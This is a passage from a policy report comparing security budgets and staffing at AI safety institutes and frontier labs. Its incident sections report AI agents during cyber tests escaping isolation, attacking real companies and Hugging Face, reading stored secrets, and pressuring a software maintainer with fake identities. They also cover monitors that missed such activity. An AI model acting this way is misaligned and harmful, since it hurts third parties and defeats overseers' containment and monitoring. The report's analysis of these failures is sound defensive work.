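Classified work would make buildings far more important. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Staff can do such work only in rooms that security officials have approved. These rooms typically have sound-resistant walls, alarms and strict lists of who may enter, and staff leave their phones outside. A leaking pipe above such a room is a security problem because plumbers without clearances need an escort and may have to open the ceiling.

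Running a large model inside a classified network would also require powerful computers on site or at another approved location. AI chips produce a lot of heat, and the cooling plants on both NIST campuses were already at capacity when the National Academies committee studied them. Boulder had so little chilled water that researchers cooled some equipment by running tap water past it and down the drain. NIST is now replacing two chillers there and has begun to modernize the Gaithersburg plant, but its budget of $34 million a year for all repairs is too small to prepare a building for this work quickly.

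The center can avoid most of that expense by using a larger agency's classified facilities. If it had to hold the weights of a closed model itself, a small new room with its own power, cooling and alarms would probably be better than an old laboratory. NIST would have to find the money, since neither the 2026 maintenance plan nor the 2027 request includes such a room.

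## What frontier labs spend on security

Frontier labs can spend far more on security than the institutes that test their models. Judging by its size and staffing policy, Anthropic probably spends between $93 million and $630 million a year on security staff alone. Even the low end is more than UK AISI's whole budget. But a lab has much more to defend, and an institute running the full security operation described above would devote a larger share of its staff to security than Anthropic does.

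### What is public

Anthropic is the easiest lab to study because it had to publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed the first version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. The best-known figures from the filing cover revenue, staff and computing, but not the security budget or the number of security employees, so an outsider has to estimate both.

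Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, gives the best clue to the size of its security team. The policy required a level of protection called the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected the standard to require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work", but did not report how many people it actually employed in those roles. "Security-adjacent" could include many engineers who spend only part of their time on security.

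The expectation probably dates from October 2024, when Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of the policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the two revisions between then and May 2025 as minor and mentions no change to staffing in its list of changes. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological weapons thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has notes on the safety levels in an appendix. The 5–10% range is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic thought necessary in 2025 than of what it promises now.

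Labs have a good reason to be vague about their security. The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) is redacted, partly to keep attackers from learning too much about current protections, but all of the company's full-time employees, now in the thousands, can read the complete version.

Jeffrey Ladish, who now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, was one of Anthropic's first two security staff. In a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he recalled that both worked on security part time in 2022. By the time of the talk, he said, the team had a few dozen people, led by Jason Clinton, formerly of Google, and was due to double soon. Ladish had left in 2022, so his later numbers are an outsider's, but they fit the policy well. If "a few dozen" means about 36, and the team had doubled by the end of 2024, it had about 72 people in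 a company of roughly 940, or 7.7%.

Larger technology companies have announced much bigger sums. In August 2021 Google promised to spend $10 billion on cybersecurity over five years, and Microsoft promised $20 billion. In 2024 Microsoft said the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on its security program, about 15% of its 228,000 employees. These figures help little in estimating what it costs to guard an AI model, because they include security for products that many millions of people use. An estimate for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta would have to start from the staff who work on AI at each company.

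### An estimate for Anthropic

Multiplying Anthropic's number of employees by the share who work on security and the annual cost per security employee gives a rough security budget. The company had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If 5% to 10% of them worked on security, the team had between 265 and 530 people.

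The cost per person is harder to estimate because Anthropic pays its staff largely in shares. Personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, or $6.304 billion at an annual rate. That is about $1.19 million for each of 5,300 employees. Stock-based pay had risen by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, and without that increase the cost falls to about $472,000 each. Both rates are probably somewhat low, because the company was growing fast and must have had fewer than 5,300 employees then. The table also shows the $350,000 rate used above for the institutes.

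| Annual cost per person | 265 people (5% of staff) | 530 people (10% of staff) |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000, as for the institutes | $93 million | $186 million |
| $472,000, without the rise in stock pay | $125 million | $250 million |
| $1.19 million, all personnel expenses | $315 million | $630 million |

The middle row is probably the best guide to the team's cash cost. The bottom row is a real cost to shareholders, but a rise in the company's share price does not make its engineers better at protecting systems.

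Even $93 million is more than UK AISI's entire budget and nine times the US center's appropriation. The highest estimate, $630 million, is nearly eight times UK AISI's budget and 63 times the US center's appropriation.

The weakest part of the estimate is the share of staff who work on security. Anthropic grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its security team may not have kept up, or needed to, because much of the cost of security is fixed. If 2% of staff worked on security, the team would have 106 people and cost $37 million a year at the lowest rate, almost six times the $6.4 million cost of the full operation for an institute. At 0.9%, the average for the largest companies in the IANS survey, it would have 48 people, hardly more than in early 2024. That seems unlikely for a company that has since had to meet its own ASL-3 standard.

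The true total could also be higher than the table shows, because the lower two rows leave out software, outside testers and computing. Anthropic rents much of its computing and has committed about $121.3 billion to Google's cloud alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Part of that price must pay for Google's guards, locks and security engineers, which estimates based on Anthropic's payroll miss.

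### Costs that no security budget shows

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen safeguards against theft of the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors. The cost of the delay is not public, but it could easily be large. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. Losing just 1% of one month's revenue would have cost it about $57 million, almost nine times the annual cost of the institute's full operation.

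The company clearly doesn't lack money. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its structure may also make such delays easier to accept. An independent trust can generally elect a majority of the directors, and its trustees are supposed to have expertise in fields that include national security.

Ladish himself guessed that protecting a lab against the most capable states would take about a third of its total budget, although he cautioned that this was not a well-calibrated estimate. Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, the sum of its revenue and its operating loss of $567 million. A third of that is $5.8 billion, about 37 times the highest estimate in the table for the same quarter.

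A third of Anthropic's current costs is probably too high a guess for security, because most of its spending goes to computing, and the cost of designing a secure system does not rise in proportion to the number of chips a company rents. But the guess still suggests that Anthropic's current security spending, though large, may be well short of what protection from a determined state would require.

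Anthropic's policy supports that reading. Its ASL-3 standard covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and less targeted state operations. It excludes state programs that specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that hold the weights. The 5–10% of staff therefore defends against most attackers, but not against a foreign intelligence service that specifically targets Anthropic. The policy reserved that defense for a higher standard, ASL-4, the minimum it required for models able to dramatically accelerate AI progress. Rijo reported that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" a similar threshold in its current policy. Its security costs will probably rise.

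### Why total spending misleads

A lab has to protect several things that an institute holding only access keys, test questions and results does not. The most important are the weights of its own models. It also holds its customers' data and runs products that they depend on all day. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous year. Anthropic has also signed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure.

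A larger organization also gives attackers more ways in. Ladish listed the parts of a lab that an attacker could target: developers' laptops, email and chat, the systems that collect training data, the code repository, the training computers, the customer interface, the public websites, and all the outside software these rely on. An institute has only some of these, and it has a hundred employees, rather than 5,300, whom a spy could bribe or deceive.

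The lab's models, which write a large and growing share of its code, are another source of risk. Anthropic warned investors that misaligned behavior could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A small institute largely avoids the work of checking AI-written code, though less so if its own engineers use AI to write their tools.

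An institute needs much the same kinds of protection as a frontier lab, however. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of 17 security controls that it planned for ASL-3 or already had. Most match the 14 duties in UK AISI's job advertisement, though Anthropic's list also includes fake model weights as bait for intruders and searches of offices for listening devices. Only one control, restricting access to model weights, is of no use to an institute without weights, although a few others mention them. An institute can apply each control on a smaller scale, but it can leave out very few.

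One of the labs' cheaper defenses does not work at an institute, because the files an institute has to protect are too small. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic describes controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave its network, which help because model weights are enormous. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection that carries one megabit per second takes about 93 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A set of 600 test questions at 1,000 bytes each would leave through the same connection in about five seconds, and a method of defeating a model's safeguards may fit in one short message. An institute has to stop people from reaching such files, because it has little chance of detecting the copying in time to stop it.

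### Security's share of the staff

As a share of staff, however, the full security operation would be far larger at either institute than the 5–10% that Anthropic expected to need. Its 18.3 full-time equivalents would be about 18% of a staff of 100, close to UK AISI's size, and about 65% of the maximum of 28 people that the US center's appropriation can pay for.

Copying the lab's ratio would leave an institute with very little. The table applies it to all three organizations.

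| | Total staff | Security staff at 5–10% | Full operation as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,300 | 265–530 | 0.3% |
| UK AISI | about 100 | 5–10 | 18% |
| US center | at most 28 | 1–3 | 65% |

At Anthropic's ratio, UK AISI could only just keep one analyst on duty at all hours, with up to five people left for everything else, and the US center could not do it. A team of 18.3 is 10% of the staff at an organization with 183 employees, and 5% at one with 366. Anthropic had passed both sizes by the end of 2024. Neither institute is likely to reach 183 employees soon, and even the $84 million US center that IFP proposed would probably have fewer than 240.

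An institute's leaders should therefore be wary of using the labs' ratio as a target. Fixed costs explain why their head of security might reasonably ask for a sixth of all posts, compared with Anthropic's 5–10%.

### Spending relative to what is protected

Comparing spending with the value of what each organization holds is harder. Revenue is the usual measure for a company, but an institute has none, so this comparison covers only companies. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $67.8 billion at an annual rate, and its security staff cost an estimated 0.14% to 0.93% of that. The largest companies in the IANS survey spent about 0.6% of revenue on security, so Anthropic may be close to an ordinary company by this measure, even though a far larger share of its staff works in security.

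Market value offers another rough comparison. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.02 trillion when it set its preliminary share price in November, EconoTimes reported. To match the lab's security spending per dollar of value, an institute with a $6.4 million security operation would have to hold material worth between $10 billion and $70 billion. Its material is probably not worth that much commercially, because a lab can cancel the institute's keys and test results lose most of their value when a model comes out. An institute with a full security operation would therefore be better protected than the lab, relative to what a thief could sell.

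But market value leaves out harm to everyone else. Instructions for getting weapons advice from a popular chatbot might sell for very little and still help somebody kill many people. Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. For a government deciding how much to spend on security, the possible harm is a better guide than the price a secret would fetch, but nobody has a reliable estimate of that harm.

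### The weakest holder of a secret

These comparisons treat each organization separately, but an attacker who wants a secret that two organizations hold can pick the one with the worse defenses. Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter jet, for which the United States spent more than $50 billion on intellectual property alone. Many companies worked on the jet, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones, used that access to get into others, and stole many of the plans.

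A simple calculation shows what this means for spending. Suppose a lab and an institute both hold the results of tests on an unreleased model. In a given year a determined attacker has a 5% chance of stealing them from the lab and a 20% chance of stealing them from the institute, and the two are independent. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 24%

Halving the lab's risk lowers the total only to 22%, while halving the institute's lowers it to 14.5%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever one holder is much weaker than the other. Past a certain point, the lab's security spending does little to protect a secret it has shared. The $6.4 million operation would cost between 1% and 7% of what Anthropic probably spends on security staff, and it could easily reduce the risk to shared secrets by more than the same money spent at the lab. The money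 would have to come from government, because a lab that paid for its examiner's security would raise doubts about the examiner's independence.

This is the best argument for holding an institute to a lab's standard despite its size, but it applies only to secrets that both hold. If the institute never has the weights, a thief who wants them has to attack the lab or the cloud companies that store them. Anthropic's 2025 policy also required the company to document how a model running on a partner's computers would meet the same security criteria. A lab that followed that rule would have to examine an institute's defenses before installing a model there.

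The institute is not always the easiest target, either. Thousands of employees at a lab may be able to see something that only a dozen testers can see at an institute, and outside contractors and early customers may have access to the same unreleased model. The institute is most exposed where it holds something that an attacker could not get by breaking into any single lab, such as its own weapons questions or a comparison of the faults in several companies' models.

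## What known failures show about money and security

The public record does not show that poorer bodies are less secure. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into other companies' systems during tests. UK AISI, which has far less money, had a similar failure but noticed it much sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic noticed theirs. Most of the causes were wrong settings, outdated assumptions and missing monitoring. More money can reduce all of these problems, but some of the richest companies in the industry still had them.

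Nearly all the cases are containment failures, in which a model under test acted on systems outside the test, so they are indirect evidence about theft. But an institute that cannot detect its own test agents sending data out would probably also have trouble detecting a spy doing so.

### Failures at UK AISI

The most serious known failure at a government institute lasted from July 25 to July 28, 2026. UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent has to solve a hacking problem. It tested seven models in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure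 one of its maintainers. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so none of them had to escape. It had also turned off the developers' filters against misuse. The programmer Simon Willison was most surprised that the agents ran without any network restrictions, especially since the institute says it already used fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Some faulty instructions also led agents to treat the task as having no permitted solution.

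On Tuesday, July 28, the security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Testers began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The activity had started on a Saturday. The institute says the delay occurred because its general monitoring was not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. Thin weekend staffing could also explain part of the delay, but even analysts on duty all weekend might not have received an alert.

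UK AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Inside AI Policy that these lessons were "good" (*Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen parts of the problem before. In April, it reported that an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. In another test, which staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's evaluation systems through an outside service, and the attempt set off a security alert. No information leaked, but AISI acknowledged in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*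 that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. It published that account on July 21, four days before agents began attacking real targets in the larger incident.

An exercise that UK AISI described on July 7 is more relevant to theft. Staff spent two weeks using AI models to attack a copy of the institute's research platform, starting with an ordinary researcher's access. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step route to other researchers' data, through a flaw that also existed on the real platform. A dishonest employee, or a thief with one stolen account, could have used the same route. The institute's basic commercial alert system flagged none of the models' activity, though a more advanced one caught some of it. Staff have since fixed the flaw.

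Finding that route cost less than £150 in model fees, and the whole exercise less than £1,000. Staff time must have cost much more. Five people at $350,000 a year each, for example, would cost about $67,000 for two weeks. Asking a model to read the platform's source code was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could separate serious flaws from false alarms. Cheap AI tools therefore help an institute most if it can keep such engineers.

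Setup errors continued after the summer's changes. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that a mistake had given models extra starting access in its hardest simulated network. The mistake mainly affects how to interpret the result, but it shows how easily even experienced testers can misconfigure a complicated environment.

### Accidental internet access in the labs' tests

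Anthropic's models broke into real organizations in four incidents, all during tests built by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates models for several labs. Each time, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

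Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. It stopped its cyber evaluations that day and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two victims it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed since January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

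The same fault affected more than one lab. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it made up a company name for one scenario without realizing that a real website used it. Models from several customers then attacked the real site. Irregular normally had 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which left little time for checking. CTV News reported in August that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular after a Meta model hacked another company.

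Willison (2026) reports three cases at Google in which the model entered a real company's systems and stopped after determining that they were real. Google knew about the cases in July but did not disclose them until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google argued that the cases did not warrant disclosure because the model had caused no harm.

Such events are hard to find with spot checks. Anthropic's July search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had attacked a real organization. A random 10% sample would have had a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of missing all six. Checking every run requires software that can distinguish forbidden attacks from those the test calls for. Irregular says existing tools flag most attacks of both kinds.

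Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt certain security practices. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers should block internet access by default, verify the settings before each evaluation and monitor every run in real time. The request presumably also applies to government institutes that test models in this way. An institute that can't afford these practices could lose access to models, even if it has never had an incident.

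### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI's failure involved much more than an open connection. While trying to find solutions to a cybersecurity test, its agents got around the controls that should have isolated them, broke into Hugging Face and took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorized message between agents to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27 and responders traced it to the agents, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

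OpenAI opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents overloaded a shared software service. Engineers rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The leaders of that response did not understand how much the agents had been communicating, because they were not clear on what the other team had seen in May. By July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on July 16, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20, the day after another alert. By then the agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

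OpenAI had the weekend coverage that a small institute struggles to afford. Its staff received the alert on Saturday, June 27, but misjudged it. Afterwards, OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed some training, and began building more isolated sandboxes and expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning.

### Outsiders who got in

A case from April 2026 is closer to the theft an institute has to fear. A small group in a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day the company announced its limited release, and had used it regularly since, according to Bloomberg's reporting as summarized in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized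 users access to Claude Mythos* linked the access to knowledge from an earlier data breach. The group used the model without needing its weights, and a thief with an institute's access credentials could do the same.

The best-known recent intrusion close to the US center was at its parent department. In 2023, hackers linked to China read Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email by using a Microsoft signing key to forge the digital passes that open mailboxes. The State Department, another victim, spotted the intrusion with detailed logs that Microsoft charged extra for at the time. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. Paying for better logs therefore helped the State Department catch the intruders, but Microsoft failed to protect its key despite being very rich.

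### How long failures went unnoticed

The table compares the cases for which enough dates are public.

| Case | What failed in the setup | Who noticed | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Open internet access without live monitoring | Its security team | 3 days |
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Isolation that agents could get around; warnings that staff misjudged | One team within days; security staff later | 54 days from first internet access to the alert that led to a full investigation |
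| Anthropic, earliest case in the first search | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, case found later | Internet access left on by mistake | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | About 7 months |

UK AISI did best, but partly because its problem was easier to see. Its agents went out of bounds in 8% of runs, compared with about one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic first searched, and one of UK AISI's agents used a kind of connection that security software commonly treats as suspicious. A less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

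Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes but shared a lack of monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. This fits UK AISI's case and most of Anthropic's, but at OpenAI some monitoring worked and people did not act on it.

### What money, continuity or premises could have prevented

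Sorting the causes takes some judgment, because no organization has published what a fix would have cost. The table gives the most plausible reading.

| Cause | More money | Staff continuity | Better premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live monitoring of tests (UK AISI, Anthropic) | Probably | Little effect | No |
| Internet access on by mistake (Anthropic, Meta) | Partly, by paying for more checks | Partly | Only with a physically separate network |
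| Internet access on by choice (UK AISI) | No | Possibly | No |
| Warnings misjudged or not passed on (OpenAI) | Little effect | Probably | No |
| Unknown flaws in the software that isolates agents (OpenAI) | Partly | Little effect | Only with a physically separate network |
| Wrong permissions in the cloud (UK AISI) | Yes, at low cost | Probably | No |

Live monitoring is the strongest case for spending more. Anthropic built monitors that block forbidden actions in real time, and in its tests they reliably caught the behavior seen in its incidents. But a different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. An institute that buys a monitor could therefore still miss the most important incidents.

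Money also improves security only where leaders direct it. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, before it knew of any of these incidents. That is more people than UK AISI employs by the lower count. The company later admitted that this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Several of the missing precautions cost almost nothing, such as testing whether the machines could reach the internet or searching again for the invented company name before each evaluation. Anthropic also thinks that clearer instructions about permitted targets might have kept Claude offline, but the evidence is mixed. When Anthropic replayed part of one incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorized, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often. When UK AISI replayed its own incident with Mythos 5, telling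 the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October). An institute therefore needs technical barriers as well as good instructions.

None of these organizations has attributed its failure to someone leaving. But OpenAI's experience shows that a warning can get lost between teams, and an institute can also lose one when the only person who understood it takes another job. Staff continuity might have helped UK AISI reconsider its rule on internet access, if someone had remembered why earlier staff accepted the risk. Long-serving staff can also be the least likely to question a familiar practice, though.

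Better buildings would have made almost no difference, since no case involved unauthorised entry, building damage or a power cut. A physically separate network would have prevented the accidental connections, but UK AISI wanted its agents online and would have connected them anyway.

### How much the cases can prove

There are too few independent cases to compare rich and poor organizations statistically. Irregular says that its customers' later disclosures all concern the same underlying issue that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, so counting each lab's announcement separately would partly count one testing company's mistake several times. The labs also run far more tests than an institute, which gives them more chances to fail. UK AISI, with about $80 million a year, is not especially poor. The US center is, but it does not appear to have published an incident report like UK AISI's, so there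 is less evidence about the poorest institute than about the others.

Which failures become public depends heavily on who looks for them and who discloses them. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement. Fortune (2026) credited The Information with first reporting Meta's case, which Meta then confirmed. An institute that publishes its failures can look less secure than a company that does not. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, which would make the record more complete. Martin was wary of legislating after every incident and thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures.

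First accounts can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (how well their behavior matches what their developers intend). By September, it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR's outside investigation could change that account again, along with conclusions about what better security would have prevented.

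Undetected thefts are the largest gap in this evidence. Two companies did not know that Claude had broken into their systems until Anthropic told them, and a foreign intelligence service would not have told them. Even a clean record would prove little after so short a time. If UK AISI and the US center had each faced a 39% chance of a theft every year, there would still be a 5% chance that neither suffered one in its first three years (0.61⁶, for six institute-years in total). This calculation assumes that the institutes would have noticed every theft.

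## Holding less and borrowing protection from larger agencies

A small institute can rely on other organizations for part of its security. If the labs keep their model weights and the Commerce Department and NIST supply monitoring, guards and vetting, the US center might need about $1 million a year for its own security instead of $6.4 million. This arrangement gives other organizations some control over the center's work. In June 2026 an executive order gave other agencies the leading role in classified cyber testing, and a week later news organizations reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on leading models.

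### Leaving material with the labs

Testing through an interface, as both institutes appear to do, keeps model weights off their computers. Labs can also make stolen keys less useful by issuing temporary accounts that expire when a test ends, so a key left in old code no longer works. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists temporary accounts among the safeguards that companies in other industries use with their auditors. Those companies also limit auditors to the files they need and show some documents only in a review room on company premises. Such measures cost an institute almost nothing, but the lab has to find staff to run them, and the people with the right experience may be busy.

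These arrangements protect the lab's secrets better than the government's. When a tester sends a weapons question through an interface, it reaches the lab's servers. Testers who work at the lab have to bring their questions into its building and onto its network. A lab that kept the questions could train its next model to answer them well. A contract can forbid this, but the institute has few ways to check whether the lab complies.

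The model's answers are also sensitive, wherever its weights are stored. Just Security points out that a foreign adversary may be able to get controlled information, such as code for a missile guidance system, through a model's interface alone. An institute's transcripts may already contain such answers, which experts obtained from a model without safeguards.

Deleting records early reduces how much a thief can take at once. Suppose the US center completes 20 evaluations a year. It would have 60 sets of full records to protect at any time if it kept them for three years, but only about five if it deleted them after 90 days (20 × 90/365).

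However, public records laws in both countries restrict what officials may destroy, and old records can be valuable. In August 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude had broken into a real organization in January. The discovery was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts, which a 90-day rule would have erased. An institute could instead move old records to offline storage that takes two people to open. This costs little, but it slows comparisons between new models and earlier ones.

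### What weaker access costs the tests

Testers with "black-box" access can only send a model questions and read its output. "Grey-box" access also lets them see some of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access lets them see all of those workings and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues define three access levels by combining these types with the information a lab shares. The last column of the table is an estimate of what each level would add to an institute's security work.

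| Level | What testers get | When it might suit | What the institute has to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | Minor updates and low-risk models | Keys, questions, transcripts |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | Large jumps in capability | Also technical details of the model and its safeguards |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result | Also retrained versions and knowledge of the whole design |

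Black-box testing can miss rare behavior. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The tester would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The public could easily make that many attempts on a popular model in a day.

With grey-box access, testers may be able to read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. They can then calculate the chance of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear. But the same numbers can help someone work out the model's size and architecture, which labs usually keep secret, so the institute has more to protect.

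Structured access partly avoids this problem. The lab keeps the weights and builds tools that let testers examine the model's internal workings through an interface. Charnock and colleagues think such methods, combined with legal and physical safeguards, can probably keep the risks of deeper access manageable. That seems right for the weights, but several of the other safeguards they list assume that the evaluator can protect what it receives. Encrypting a document before sending it, for example, does not help if an intruder already controls the tester's laptop.

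In practice, the labs decide how much access to give. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites the pre-release tests by the US center and UK AISI as examples of deeper access than outsiders usually get, but describes access to models' internal workings as highly limited across the industry. UK AISI also had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, while the longest evaluations that Charnock and colleagues describe take more than 20 working days. A short test exposes keys and files for less time, but it also gives testers less chance to find a fault in their own methods.

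### Using the parent department's services

NIST already runs a computer network, and the Commerce Department oversees the guards on NIST's campuses. If the two supplied monitoring, guards and vetting for free, the center would still need a few specialists who understand AI testing. It might manage with three, one for its test systems, one for keys and data, and one to handle incidents. At $350,000 each, they would cost $1.05 million a year, or 10.5% of the center's appropriation.

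The center would then share its parent agency's weaknesses. NIST's network administrators could read its files unless the center encrypted them and held the keys itself. Hackers read the Commerce secretary's email in 2023, and a similar intrusion might also expose the center's messages to the labs. NIST's analysts would also have to learn which hacking on the center's machines is part of a test.

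The best public evidence on the defenses of UK AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026). DSIT rated its "cyber and resilience" risk as very likely, with a high impact, which made it red. It had formed this risk category in December 2025 by merging two others, one of which included intruders gaining access to sensitive data. DSIT had rated that one as likely, with a very high impact, and reported that neither risk had materialized during the year.

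According to the same report, DSIT fully complied with only one of the Treasury's five principles of risk management. Its internal auditors gave it a "moderate" opinion, found that it was still short of capacity and skills, and noted that the loss of experienced staff had affected the stability of its controls. DSIT also raised its estimate of the chance that it would lack digital skills from "possible" to "likely".

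A red rating may reflect how many attackers the government faces rather than bad defenses, and a department that examines its systems honestly will find more problems. DSIT also had a lot to offer a small institute. It took over the Government Cyber Directorate in June 2025 and had a £210 million action plan for government cybersecurity. It tested its systems against a government-wide standard, GovAssure, and ran a central service that scans public bodies' internet domains for flaws and fixes them.

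The larger problem for UK AISI is that both cyber entries in DSIT's list of main risks are about public services going down. A spy could copy test results without causing an outage that anyone would notice, and scanning internet domains would not reveal a spy who came in through a researcher's stolen account. A parent organisation's services are therefore most useful for ordinary protection, such as updates, secure laptops and staff checks, and least useful for detecting the theft an institute fears most.

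An institute's parent agency can also change. On July 22, 2026, eight days after the House of Commons ordered the DSIT report to be printed, the government announced that UK AISI would move to the Cabinet Office. An institute that relies completely on shared services may have to renegotiate all of them after a reorganization it had little say in.

### The June 2026 executive order

Security agencies can offer much stronger protection than an ordinary department because they have guarded buildings, classified networks, cleared staff and analysts who work at night. In the United States, President Trump brought them into AI testing with an order he signed in private on June 2, 2026. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation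 and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

| Body | Role in testing |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps develop classified cyber tests and a voluntary program for labs; its director decides which models are "covered frontier models" |
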